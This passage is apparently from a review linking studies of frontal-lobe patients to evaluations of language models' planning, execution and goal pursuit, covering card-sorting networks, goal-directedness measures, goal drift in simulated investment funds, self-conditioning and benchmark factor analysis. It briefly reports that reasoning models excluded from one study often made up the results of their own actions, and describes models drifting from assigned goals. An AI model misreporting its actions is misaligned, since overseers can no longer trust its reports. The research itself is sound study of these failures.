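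The difference between proactive and reactive control resembles a distinction in prospective memory, between watching for a cue and relying on the cue to bring an intention back. It may help explain why some frontal patients do well in the consulting room. In the AX test, the X prompts the person to think back to the previous letter. In the Hotel task, nothing happens at the three-minute mark, so a person who relies on reactive control has nothing to react to. If this explanation is right, patients who make many BX errors and few AY errors should divide their time badly in the Hotel task, and unexpected tones should help them more than they help other patients.

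### Active and latent memory

Three-year-olds who keep sorting cards by an old rule can usually answer questions about the new one. Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, reproduced this in a single network by giving it two kinds of memory. Active memory, which supports the new rule, is the sustained firing of units that represent the current rule. Latent memory is a change in the strength of connections that builds up as the network sorts cards. It supports the old rule and lasts after the units stop firing.

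An example with invented numbers shows how someone can answer correctly but act wrongly. Suppose active memory supports sorting by color with a strength of 2, and practice has left latent support for sorting by shape with a strength of 3.

- "Where do red things go in the color game?" mentions no shape, so color wins by 2 to 0, and the answer is right.
- A card with a red truck has a color and a shape. Shape wins by 3 to 2, and the card goes in the wrong place.
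- "Where does the red truck go in the color game?" also brings in the shape. Shape wins by 3 to 2 again, and now the answer is wrong too.

Munakata and Yerys found this pattern in children, and the network produces it without separate memories for talking and acting. If active support grows to 4, as it might when an older child's prefrontal cortex sustains activity better, all three responses are correct.

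The network also explains why a child may be able to switch rules in one task but not in another. With an active support of 2 in both tasks, the child would overcome a habit of strength 1 but not one of strength 3. An observer who saw only the scores might infer two separate abilities to switch.

The network's success with children doesn't show that frontal patients fail for the same reason, because the patients' brains are damaged rather than still developing. The network applies best to Milner's card sorters, who had practiced the old rule. It applies less well to Luria's patient, who had no competing habit, except perhaps sitting still.

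### Whether continuous firing keeps a goal

All these models assume that neurons hold a goal by continuing to fire. In the 2010s researchers began to challenge that assumption, and Miller himself was one of the leading critics.

The objection is that averaging can make brief bursts look like steady firing. Because neurons are noisy, researchers traditionally averaged their firing over many trials. Suppose a neuron fires one short burst per trial, at a random moment out of ten. Over a hundred trials, each moment contains about ten bursts, so the average looks steady, although the neuron was silent for nine tenths of every trial. In 2016, Mikael Lundqvist, Miller and colleagues examined single trials in monkeys and found brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity where the averages had suggested continuous activity.

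If firing stops between bursts, something else has to preserve the memory. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that synapses preserve it. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its terminals, and for a second or so its next signals are stronger. The connections among recently active neurons therefore hold a trace of the memory even when those neurons aren't firing. A burst of equal input to every neuron will then reactivate only the recently active pattern. Storing a memory this way would save energy and might protect it from interference while the neurons are quiet.

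Christos Constantinidis and colleagues defended continuous firing in 2018, arguing that many prefrontal neurons do fire through the delay and that their firing is related to what the monkey does next. When a monkey has to remember a location, for instance, a small drift in the activity goes with a small error in the same direction. They also questioned whether rhythms recorded from a whole patch of tissue reveal what its individual neurons are doing. A group of neurons can be continuously active even if each one fires only now and then.

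Sustained firing and temporary synaptic changes may serve different purposes. In 2019, Nicolas Masse and colleagues trained artificial networks with changeable synapses. The networks could hold an item with little firing, but they relied more on sustained activity when they had to transform it. Keeping a goal active is probably more like transforming an item than just holding one. In Miller and Cohen's theory, a goal has to influence other pathways throughout the task, and a silent synapse can't bias those pathways until some activity passes through it.

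The dispute therefore affects the idea that a goal is either active or gone more than it affects the idea of top-down bias. If goals can be stored silently, a person could retain a rule that isn't currently influencing their behavior. Asking "What does a plus mean?" might reactivate the rule even when seeing a plus sign flash by among letters doesn't. This is another possible explanation of goal neglect, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

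Most of these experiments have delays of a few seconds. Continuous firing and traces that fade in a second or two probably don't explain how someone remembers for an hour to take bread out of the oven. GP remembered his four actions through 15 minutes of other work, almost certainly using long-term memory. Miller and Cohen attribute lasting memories to the hippocampus and suggest that it works with the prefrontal cortex when people plan ahead, but they don't model how.

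### What damage to one mechanism could and couldn't produce

Weakening the goal input in the Stroop network is enough to produce several of the dissociations seen in patients. Routine tasks survive while tasks that go against habit fail, as in the first row of the Stroop table. If the model has two kinds of memory, a weak goal can also explain why a person states a rule and then breaks it. If the weakness is mild, the person may do well when an examiner keeps away anything that competes with the goal, but do badly at home. All of these are single dissociations in which the easier task survives.

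A gate can also produce double dissociations, because closing it makes the current goal easier to hold and a new goal harder to adopt. The usual argument from double dissociation doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that losing some of a shared resource never improves a score. In the table of gates, the one fixed at 0.02 resists distraction well but adopts a new goal badly, and the one fixed at 0.2 does the reverse. Two patients with these faults would seem to have lost separate capacities for concentration and flexibility.

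Damage in different places can also impair different tasks, even when the tasks use the same mechanism on different information. In experiments by Rebecca Dias and colleagues, monkeys with orbital damage had trouble when the reward moved from one shape to another, and monkeys with lateral damage had trouble when they had to attend to a different feature. O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues (2002) reproduced this double dissociation with a network whose frontal units all work alike, but some represent particular features and others represent whole dimensions, such as color or shape. As in Plaut's reading network, the dissociation reflects a real division of labor, but the units differ in what they represent rather than in the kind of inhibition they perform, as some researchers had proposed for the monkeys.

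A weaker goal can't explain why a patient follows a new rule but can't answer an easy question about it, because following the rule takes a stronger memory than answering the question does.

A weaker goal also doesn't explain why someone who follows plans well would be bad at making them. The networks receive a goal or learn when to store one, but none of them works out a series of steps in advance. Burgess and colleagues linked planning deficits to the right dorsolateral cortex and rule-breaking to the left side. Both sides may hold goals, with one side representing plans and the other representing rules. But a theory that can assign new contents to a region after every dissociation is hard to disprove, so it would have to predict which contents go together before anyone tests the patients.

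Laplane's inactive patients fit these models worst. In Miller and Cohen's theory, a person without prefrontal bias falls back on habit, or behaves haphazardly where no habit exists. That describes utilization behavior fairly well, but not someone who sits for hours doing nothing. O'Reilly and Frank's model seems more promising because its NoGo neurons can hold back actions as well as memories, but it predicts the wrong effect for many of these patients. Their damage destroys the inner part of the globus pallidus, which in the model helps keep the gates closed. Losing it should leave the gates open and make the patients act too readily. To explain why they do so little, the model would need an addition, such as a separate signal that makes an action worth starting.

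## Planning, execution and goal pursuit measured separately in language models

Researchers built the networks in those theories to imitate people. Large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or operate software, weren't built for that purpose, but researchers can still ask which part of a task the models fail at.

Some early studies of language models used the tests that clinicians give patients. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) gave four chatbots a set of Italian tests of frontal function. GPT-3.5 explained metaphors and idioms about as well as healthy people do, but it scored 7 out of 36 on a written version of the Tower of London, which would put a person below the first percentile. All four chatbots were severely impaired on the Tower of London, but GPT-4 was in the normal range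 on every other test.

The test requires an understanding of spatial relations as well as planning, as Loconte and colleagues point out, and the chatbots had to work from a verbal description of the pegs. GPT-4's scores therefore may not show a specific loss of planning, although a clinician might diagnose one from them. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers designed tasks that separate the components better.

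### Capability-conditioned goal-directedness

If a model builds a poor tower of blocks, it may be bad at judging heights, or it may judge heights well and not bother to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to distinguish these. They define goal-directedness as the degree to which a model uses its capabilities toward a given goal, and measure it as

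goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (attainable return − random return).

The return is the model's score on the task. The random return is what random actions would earn, and the attainable return is what the model would earn if it made full use of its capabilities. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Random | Attainable | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
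| Model A | 10 | 18 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 10 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |

Model A does better on the task than Model B, but it achieves only half the improvement over chance that it is capable of. Model B achieves all of the improvement it is capable of, which is smaller than Model A's potential improvement.

The attainable return is the hard part, because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the necessary abilities one at a time. In their simplest task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers proceeded as follows:

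1. In a separate test, ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record how far off it is.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add to each an error drawn at random from those recorded.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem highest. Their true combined height is what the model could have achieved.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

They did the same for three more complicated tasks:

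| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest two-block tower, with heights unknown | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating heights, choosing the best division |
| Plan and Execute | The same, and then build the towers | The same three, and building specified towers |
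| Combined | The same, with heights unknown | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the status reports. The tasks were otherwise small, with at most five blocks, which can form two towers in only 15 ways.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. None was clearly fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without measuring them again. Two of its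 readings were 10.17 and 10.29 centimeters, which differ by far less than the likely error in either.

No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so they scored lower on goal-directedness even though they were more capable builders.

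A longer conversation can make a model less accurate, which might explain why performance falls in the larger tasks. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through all the steps of a task in one conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the steps themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the drop. Encouragement helped only a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

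The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. The evidence is limited, since all the tasks involve blocks and several require the same component abilities. The researchers themselves would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings.

The measure also assumes that a model does its best on the separate tests. If it takes too few measurements there too, the estimate of its attainable return will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have lost track of the need for accuracy, never considered it, or stopped early because its developers had trained it to give short answers. In three of the tasks, Everitt and colleagues also had to hint to the models that their first idea for dividing the blocks might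 not be the best, so the instructions helped the models keep track of the goal.

All eight models are now old. The study also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The study's lasting contribution is its method, which resembles Burgess's separate scoring of each stage in the Greenwich test.

### Comparing actions with internal representations

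An agent can make a wrong move while pursuing the right goal. For example, someone walking to the station will turn left if they wrongly believe it is to the left. When a language model makes this kind of mistake, researchers can try to read the mistaken belief from the model's internal activity.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. The model was shown a whole grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more wrong moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

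Next, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Its predictions formed a rough map of the grid as the model represented it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid.

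That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them shorten the path, so even an inaccurate map would agree with many wrong moves by chance. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map (87% against 83%). The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this looser standard makes it easier for any move to count as right.

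They also looked for plans by using a probe to predict the model's moves from its internal activity. The probe predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time from activity just before the written reasoning began, and 66% of the time from activity just after it ended. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with the earlier activity, but it still got all five right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning may therefore replace a vague plan of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

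A map or a plan can be decoded from a model's activity without the model using it, just as a brain region can be active during a task that doesn't depend on it. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, only when they altered all the layers at once, at particular points in the text.

One of the behavioral tests produced something that resembles utilization behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having. It still reached the goal in 99% of these runs, so the key diverted it but did not replace the goal.

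### Execution when the plan is supplied

To test whether a model can carry out a plan, researchers can remove the need to make one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (34) and "chair" (−12), the correct answers are 34 and then 22. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

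Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed without error half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it would make the model reliable on tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

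In the experiment, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95% would have had the same effect.

The researchers suspected that a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so they varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy when the record was long, but size did not protect them from the effect of errors in it. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning arises because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation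 of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models failed at more than six steps without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were leading models in autumn 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

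This is good evidence that execution can fail when planning isn't needed. But the task tests only a narrow kind of execution, because each new word specifies the next step. In that respect it is closer to the control condition in Owen's study, in which patients copied moves one at a time, than to the Hotel task, in which patients had to remember to switch jobs without being prompted.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

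A 2025 dispute about the Tower of Hanoi also centered on execution. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve the puzzle with a few disks but failed completely by about ten. Giving the models the solution procedure made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this and similar results from three other puzzles as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

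Sinha and colleagues think the models had the plan but failed to execute it, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. The models also failed when they were given the procedure, which supports this interpretation. But correct opening moves don't prove that a model has the whole plan, and a model can copy a procedure without understanding how to apply it.

Alex Lawsen objected to the tests themselves, arguing in a reply that the models had run out of room to write their answers. A puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. If each move takes ten tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), the answer alone takes over 300,000 tokens, several times the study's limit. The objection is sound for the largest puzzles. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which should have fit unless the reasoning had already used up the space.

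Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so the models could only fail. That mistake doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results. He also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This shows that they could specify the procedure, which is different from carrying it out move by move.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of doing this. Their system instead had several fresh copies of the model propose each move. Each copy saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and the system accepted a move once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes.

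Voting works because the copies rarely make the same error. If each copy is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and each move has only one wrong option, then requiring a four-vote lead means the wrong option wins about once in 96 million moves. The system then has a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle. Starting afresh for each move also prevents self-conditioning, because no copy's input contains a long record of earlier mistakes.

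The million-move solution shows that good organization can make up for unreliable execution. It provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task.

### Working out the best action without taking it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests a model on a set of buttons with different average rewards. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons to each button's average reward and picks the button with the highest total.

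The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out this rule, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time, but when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It chose the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

This may only superficially resemble the case of Luria's patient, who said that he must raise his hand and didn't. The calculation counted as correct if the correct button had the highest value, so the model could have calculated the values correctly and then failed to compare them. The result does partly avoid Munakata and Yerys's objection that stating a rule is easier than following it, because the model worked out the values immediately before choosing.

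The gap may also be specific to trying something new. In a related experiment, the model first had to press every button once, and then did almost as well as the standard rule. That requirement shouldn't have helped so much if the model were generally unable to act on what it knew. Smaller versions of Gemma 2 also explored more after further training with rewards, especially when they earned a bonus for trying new buttons.

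The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, made a different mistake. When one button appeared many times in the record of earlier presses, the model nearly always pressed that button again, even when the reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version rarely did this. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to apply to larger models too, but they tested only these three sizes, and newer models have long since surpassed all three.

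### Goal drift

In the button experiment, a model can go wrong on a single press. Other studies test whether a model keeps to a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different stocks. The models then received news stories and emails from investors that favored the other goal, but none contained an order to switch.

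The researchers measured drift against a run with no such pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in that run and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted when given a plain statement of the goal, but they drifted far less when given an explicit instruction to pursue only that goal.

Models did worse when they had to return to a goal after pursuing another. In this version, they had to make money first and switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer a model had spent making money, the more it drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched correctly, even after 64 rounds of trading, but GPT-4o mini often failed after 16. Models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

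Most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so forgetting instructions given tens of thousands of words earlier does not seem to fully explain the drift. When they kept the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that models tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

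A patient with goal neglect can still state the requirement they neglect. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked at the end, so this drift is not quite goal neglect.

Newer models present a closer parallel. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently put the fund back on course.

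In the hardest version, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget. They may have neglected one requirement among several or, at least in some cases, misunderstood the instructions. GPT-5 mini also had trouble when the instruction about existing stocks was less explicit, and clearer wording fixed the problem.

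These results fit well with self-conditioning. In both cases, a record of mistakes, whether wrong sums or wrong stock purchases, makes further mistakes more likely. Reasoning removed the problem entirely in Sinha's experiment but only reduced it here, perhaps because a model can work out a sum from scratch but has to deal with the stocks it already holds.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that resist drift just give more weight to the instructions that set up the task. They placed a direct order to pursue the opposite goal right after those instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the original goal in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B was the next most resistant to the new order, though it was prone to drift in other tests. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B but usually obeyed the new order. This looks like a double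 dissociation between resisting a contrary order and resisting a contrary history. The result needs repeating because each model had only ten runs, and obeying the latest order may be a reasonable reading of conflicting instructions.

Early results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. Arike and colleagues had already warned that their trading task was too easy for comparing the best models, so even if newer models don't drift under ordinary pressure, they may not keep to a goal through days of real work.

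### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own doesn't separate planning, execution and goal pursuit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to 50%. In a 2025 paper, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

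Completing a long task requires a model to plan it, carry out the steps and keep to the goal. Suppose that these succeed or fail independently, and that two models attempt the same eight-hour task:

| | Planning | Execution | Keeping to the goal | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model D | 80% | 80% | 78% | 50% |

Model C and Model D both have a time horizon of eight hours. A better plan would make Model C succeed every time, but would raise Model D's success rate only to 62%.

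A rising horizon is just as ambiguous. By the formula for H, a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step can go twice as long without an error, even if it is no better at planning or keeping to its goal. The time horizon helps estimate how much work a model can take over, much as a total score on the Six Elements test helps predict trouble in daily life. To find out why a model fails beyond its horizon, researchers would have to supply the plan in some runs, remind the model of its goal in others, and see which extends the horizon more.

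## The argument from human dissociations to artificial systems

The patient studies suggest testing machines separately for bad planning and for drifting from a good plan, but a language model is not a brain. The inference from patients to machines has a weak form and a strong form, and the evidence for the two differs greatly.

### The weak argument

1. Some people score high on intelligence tests and pursue goals badly.
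2. So a high score on such tests doesn't guarantee good goal pursuit.
3. The usual benchmarks for AI systems resemble intelligence tests, because they consist mostly of short, clearly stated problems with known answers.
4. So a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good goal pursuit in a machine, and anyone who needs to know about it has to measure it separately.

The cases of EVR and VB are enough for the first two steps, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. The argument is about what a test score guarantees, so it would be stronger if, as Duncan might object, EVR had lost fluid intelligence that his IQ score didn't reflect.

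Patients show that intelligence and goal pursuit can separate in people, but the inference to machines is less secure. In a language model, the same training might improve both so closely together that testing goal pursuit separately would add no information. The human cases are still a reason to run that test. Everitt and colleagues did, and found that most of the models they tested performed worse than their separate abilities allowed. Results like this support the claim that the two can separate in models, independently of the patient studies, which remain useful because they suggest which failures to look for.

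Even if the weak argument is sound, it justifies only measuring capability separately from goal pursuit, not testing planning, plan following and prospective memory individually.

### The strong argument

1. Brain damage can impair planning, plan following and the other parts of goal pursuit separately.
2. Artificial systems divide along the same lines as the human brain.
3. So a test of each human capacity will measure a separate trait in a machine.

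The first premise is only partly established. The separation between planning and plan following has the best evidence, and many of the other separations are single dissociations. The second premise is much more doubtful, because human dissociations come from damage to an evolved brain, while training adjusts all of a language model's connections together.

A stroke damages a system that used to work, whereas a model that fails at a long task may never have had the missing ability. Its failures may be more like those of a three-year-old sorting cards than those of a patient. Differences among healthy people would be a fairer comparison, and Miyake found that executive functions overlap considerably in healthy people.

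A network trained as a whole can still develop specialized parts. Plaut's reading network developed a division of labor that he hadn't built in. Researchers can deliberately damage language models to investigate whether these also develop a division of labor.

### Disabling parts of a language model

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues had already carried one human dissociation over to machines, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). People can lose much of their language and still reason, and the models of that time wrote fluently but reasoned poorly. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a matching division inside the models, using a method from brain imaging:

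1. Give the model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and record the activity of its units.
2. Select the 1% of units whose activity is most reliably higher for sentences.
3. Disable those units and test the model's grammar. Then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units.

Disabling the language units severely damaged grammar in all ten models, while disabling random units had little effect. With random units disabled, a small Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When its language units were disabled, it mostly repeated the word "fool".

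The same method worked much less well for reasoning. The researchers looked for an equivalent of the multiple-demand network by identifying units that were more active during hard arithmetic than easy arithmetic. Disabling these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models. Units for reasoning about other people's beliefs were found in four. Even the language result differs from the human one. People with severe language loss can often still do arithmetic, but a model without its language units can't process any question, so it fails at every task.

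*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the reasoning tests to 11 language models and five models that also process images. Disabling the selected units did no more harm than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least active units did the most harm. Disabling the units selected for arithmetic also harmed performance on questions about beliefs more than disabling the units selected for beliefs did.

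One possible reason is that Jamaa and colleagues disabled units by setting their activity to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activity in a working model is seldom zero, so zeroing a unit can disrupt the rest of the network even if the unit contributed nothing to the task. The subtractivity assumption in patient studies can fail in a similar way.

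The choice of units may matter more. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and calculated for each unit

score = (activity on the original − activity on the altered problem) × sensitivity of the answer to that unit.

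Suppose one unit's activity changes from 10 to 2 but the answer doesn't depend on it, while another's changes from 3 to 1 and the answer's sensitivity to it is 0.5. The brain-imaging method would probably pick the first unit because its activity changes more. Multiplying the size of the change by the sensitivity gives the first unit a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Brain imaging in people can likewise pick out regions whose activity changes without affecting the answer.

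Han and colleagues tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They took the top 0.1% of units for one task, replaced their activity with activity from an altered version of the problem, and measured the effect on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they didn't.

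| Units selected for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The 25.9% average somewhat overstates the result because 20 of the 46 tasks are formal reasoning and supply about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives about 19%, which is still a clear separation. Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain it, because GPT-2, an old model that can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning problems, separated language from the other domains but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

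This is good evidence that a system trained as a whole can develop specialized parts. Han and colleagues suggest that these parts develop because they keep different computations from interfering with one another. However, Hanna and colleagues had earlier found little overlap even among the circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks, so the unity of each domain may depend on how researchers measure it.

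The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for the strong argument. Han and colleagues call their formal tasks "multiple demand" tasks, but these are arithmetic, logic and computer code. None requires a model to keep a goal through distraction, divide its time or start work unprompted. Duncan's network also serves demanding tasks of nearly every kind, whereas disabling the models' formal units lowered performance on other tasks by only 3%. Language models may have human-like divisions between subject areas but not between the abilities involved in pursuing a goal.

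### A general factor in AI benchmarks

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, as people's scores on different cognitive tests do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation among models, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. If one ability explains nearly all the variation in scores, separate tests seem redundant.

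But progress over time can create such a factor by itself, as these invented scores show:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Older model 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Newer model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model 2 | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Across all four models, the two scores correlate at 0.88, because newer models are better at both. Krakauer acknowledges this problem and also analyzes separate periods. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024 and 64% among models from late 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models, which can yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the abilities were unrelated.

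The benchmarks are also too similar to settle the question. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, science, school mathematics, harder mathematics and programming. A strong factor among them doesn't show whether a model that scores well on all five will remember an instruction after six hours of work. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence partly because their benchmarks were so similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the 75% as a reason for more kinds of test, since current benchmarks seem to measure much the same thing.

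People have a general factor too, and it didn't account for the deficit on the Hotel task in Roca's patients. So specific abilities can fail separately even when there is a general factor. But because of that factor, anyone who proposes a new trait has to show that it predicts something benchmark scores don't.

### Notes, tools and reminders

A model can keep its plan in a file, and a separate program can restate the goal or check each step. These aids make it hard to tell what the model itself lacks. A model that forgets instructions may do well with a notes file, just as GP did well once an examiner prompted him.

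This objection is a good reason not to treat a score as a fixed property of a model, since the score depends on the model, tools and instructions together and may change when any of them changes. Separate tests are still useful because they help a developer decide what to add. A notes file can store an instruction so that the model doesn't have to remember it, but the model still has to open the file at the right time. An alarm can signal when to act. If a model has both and doesn't use either, better storage won't help.

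Testers should therefore run a model both with and without its usual aids. The run with aids better predicts how the system will behave in use, and the run without them shows how much of that behavior depends on the aids.

### Agency as several dimensions

Philosophers have reached a similar division by another route. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes an agent by its position on five dimensions:

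- Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance.
- Autonomy is functioning without outside intervention, which at a minimum means starting one's own behavior.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without needing someone else to carry out the action.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another, over a long period.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on them.

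On this account, it often makes no sense to ask which of two systems has "more" agency, because each may score higher on a different dimension. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes and have very little efficacy, but score high on the other dimensions. Laplane's patients would score low on autonomy, and the architect who could no longer produce designs would score low on planning.

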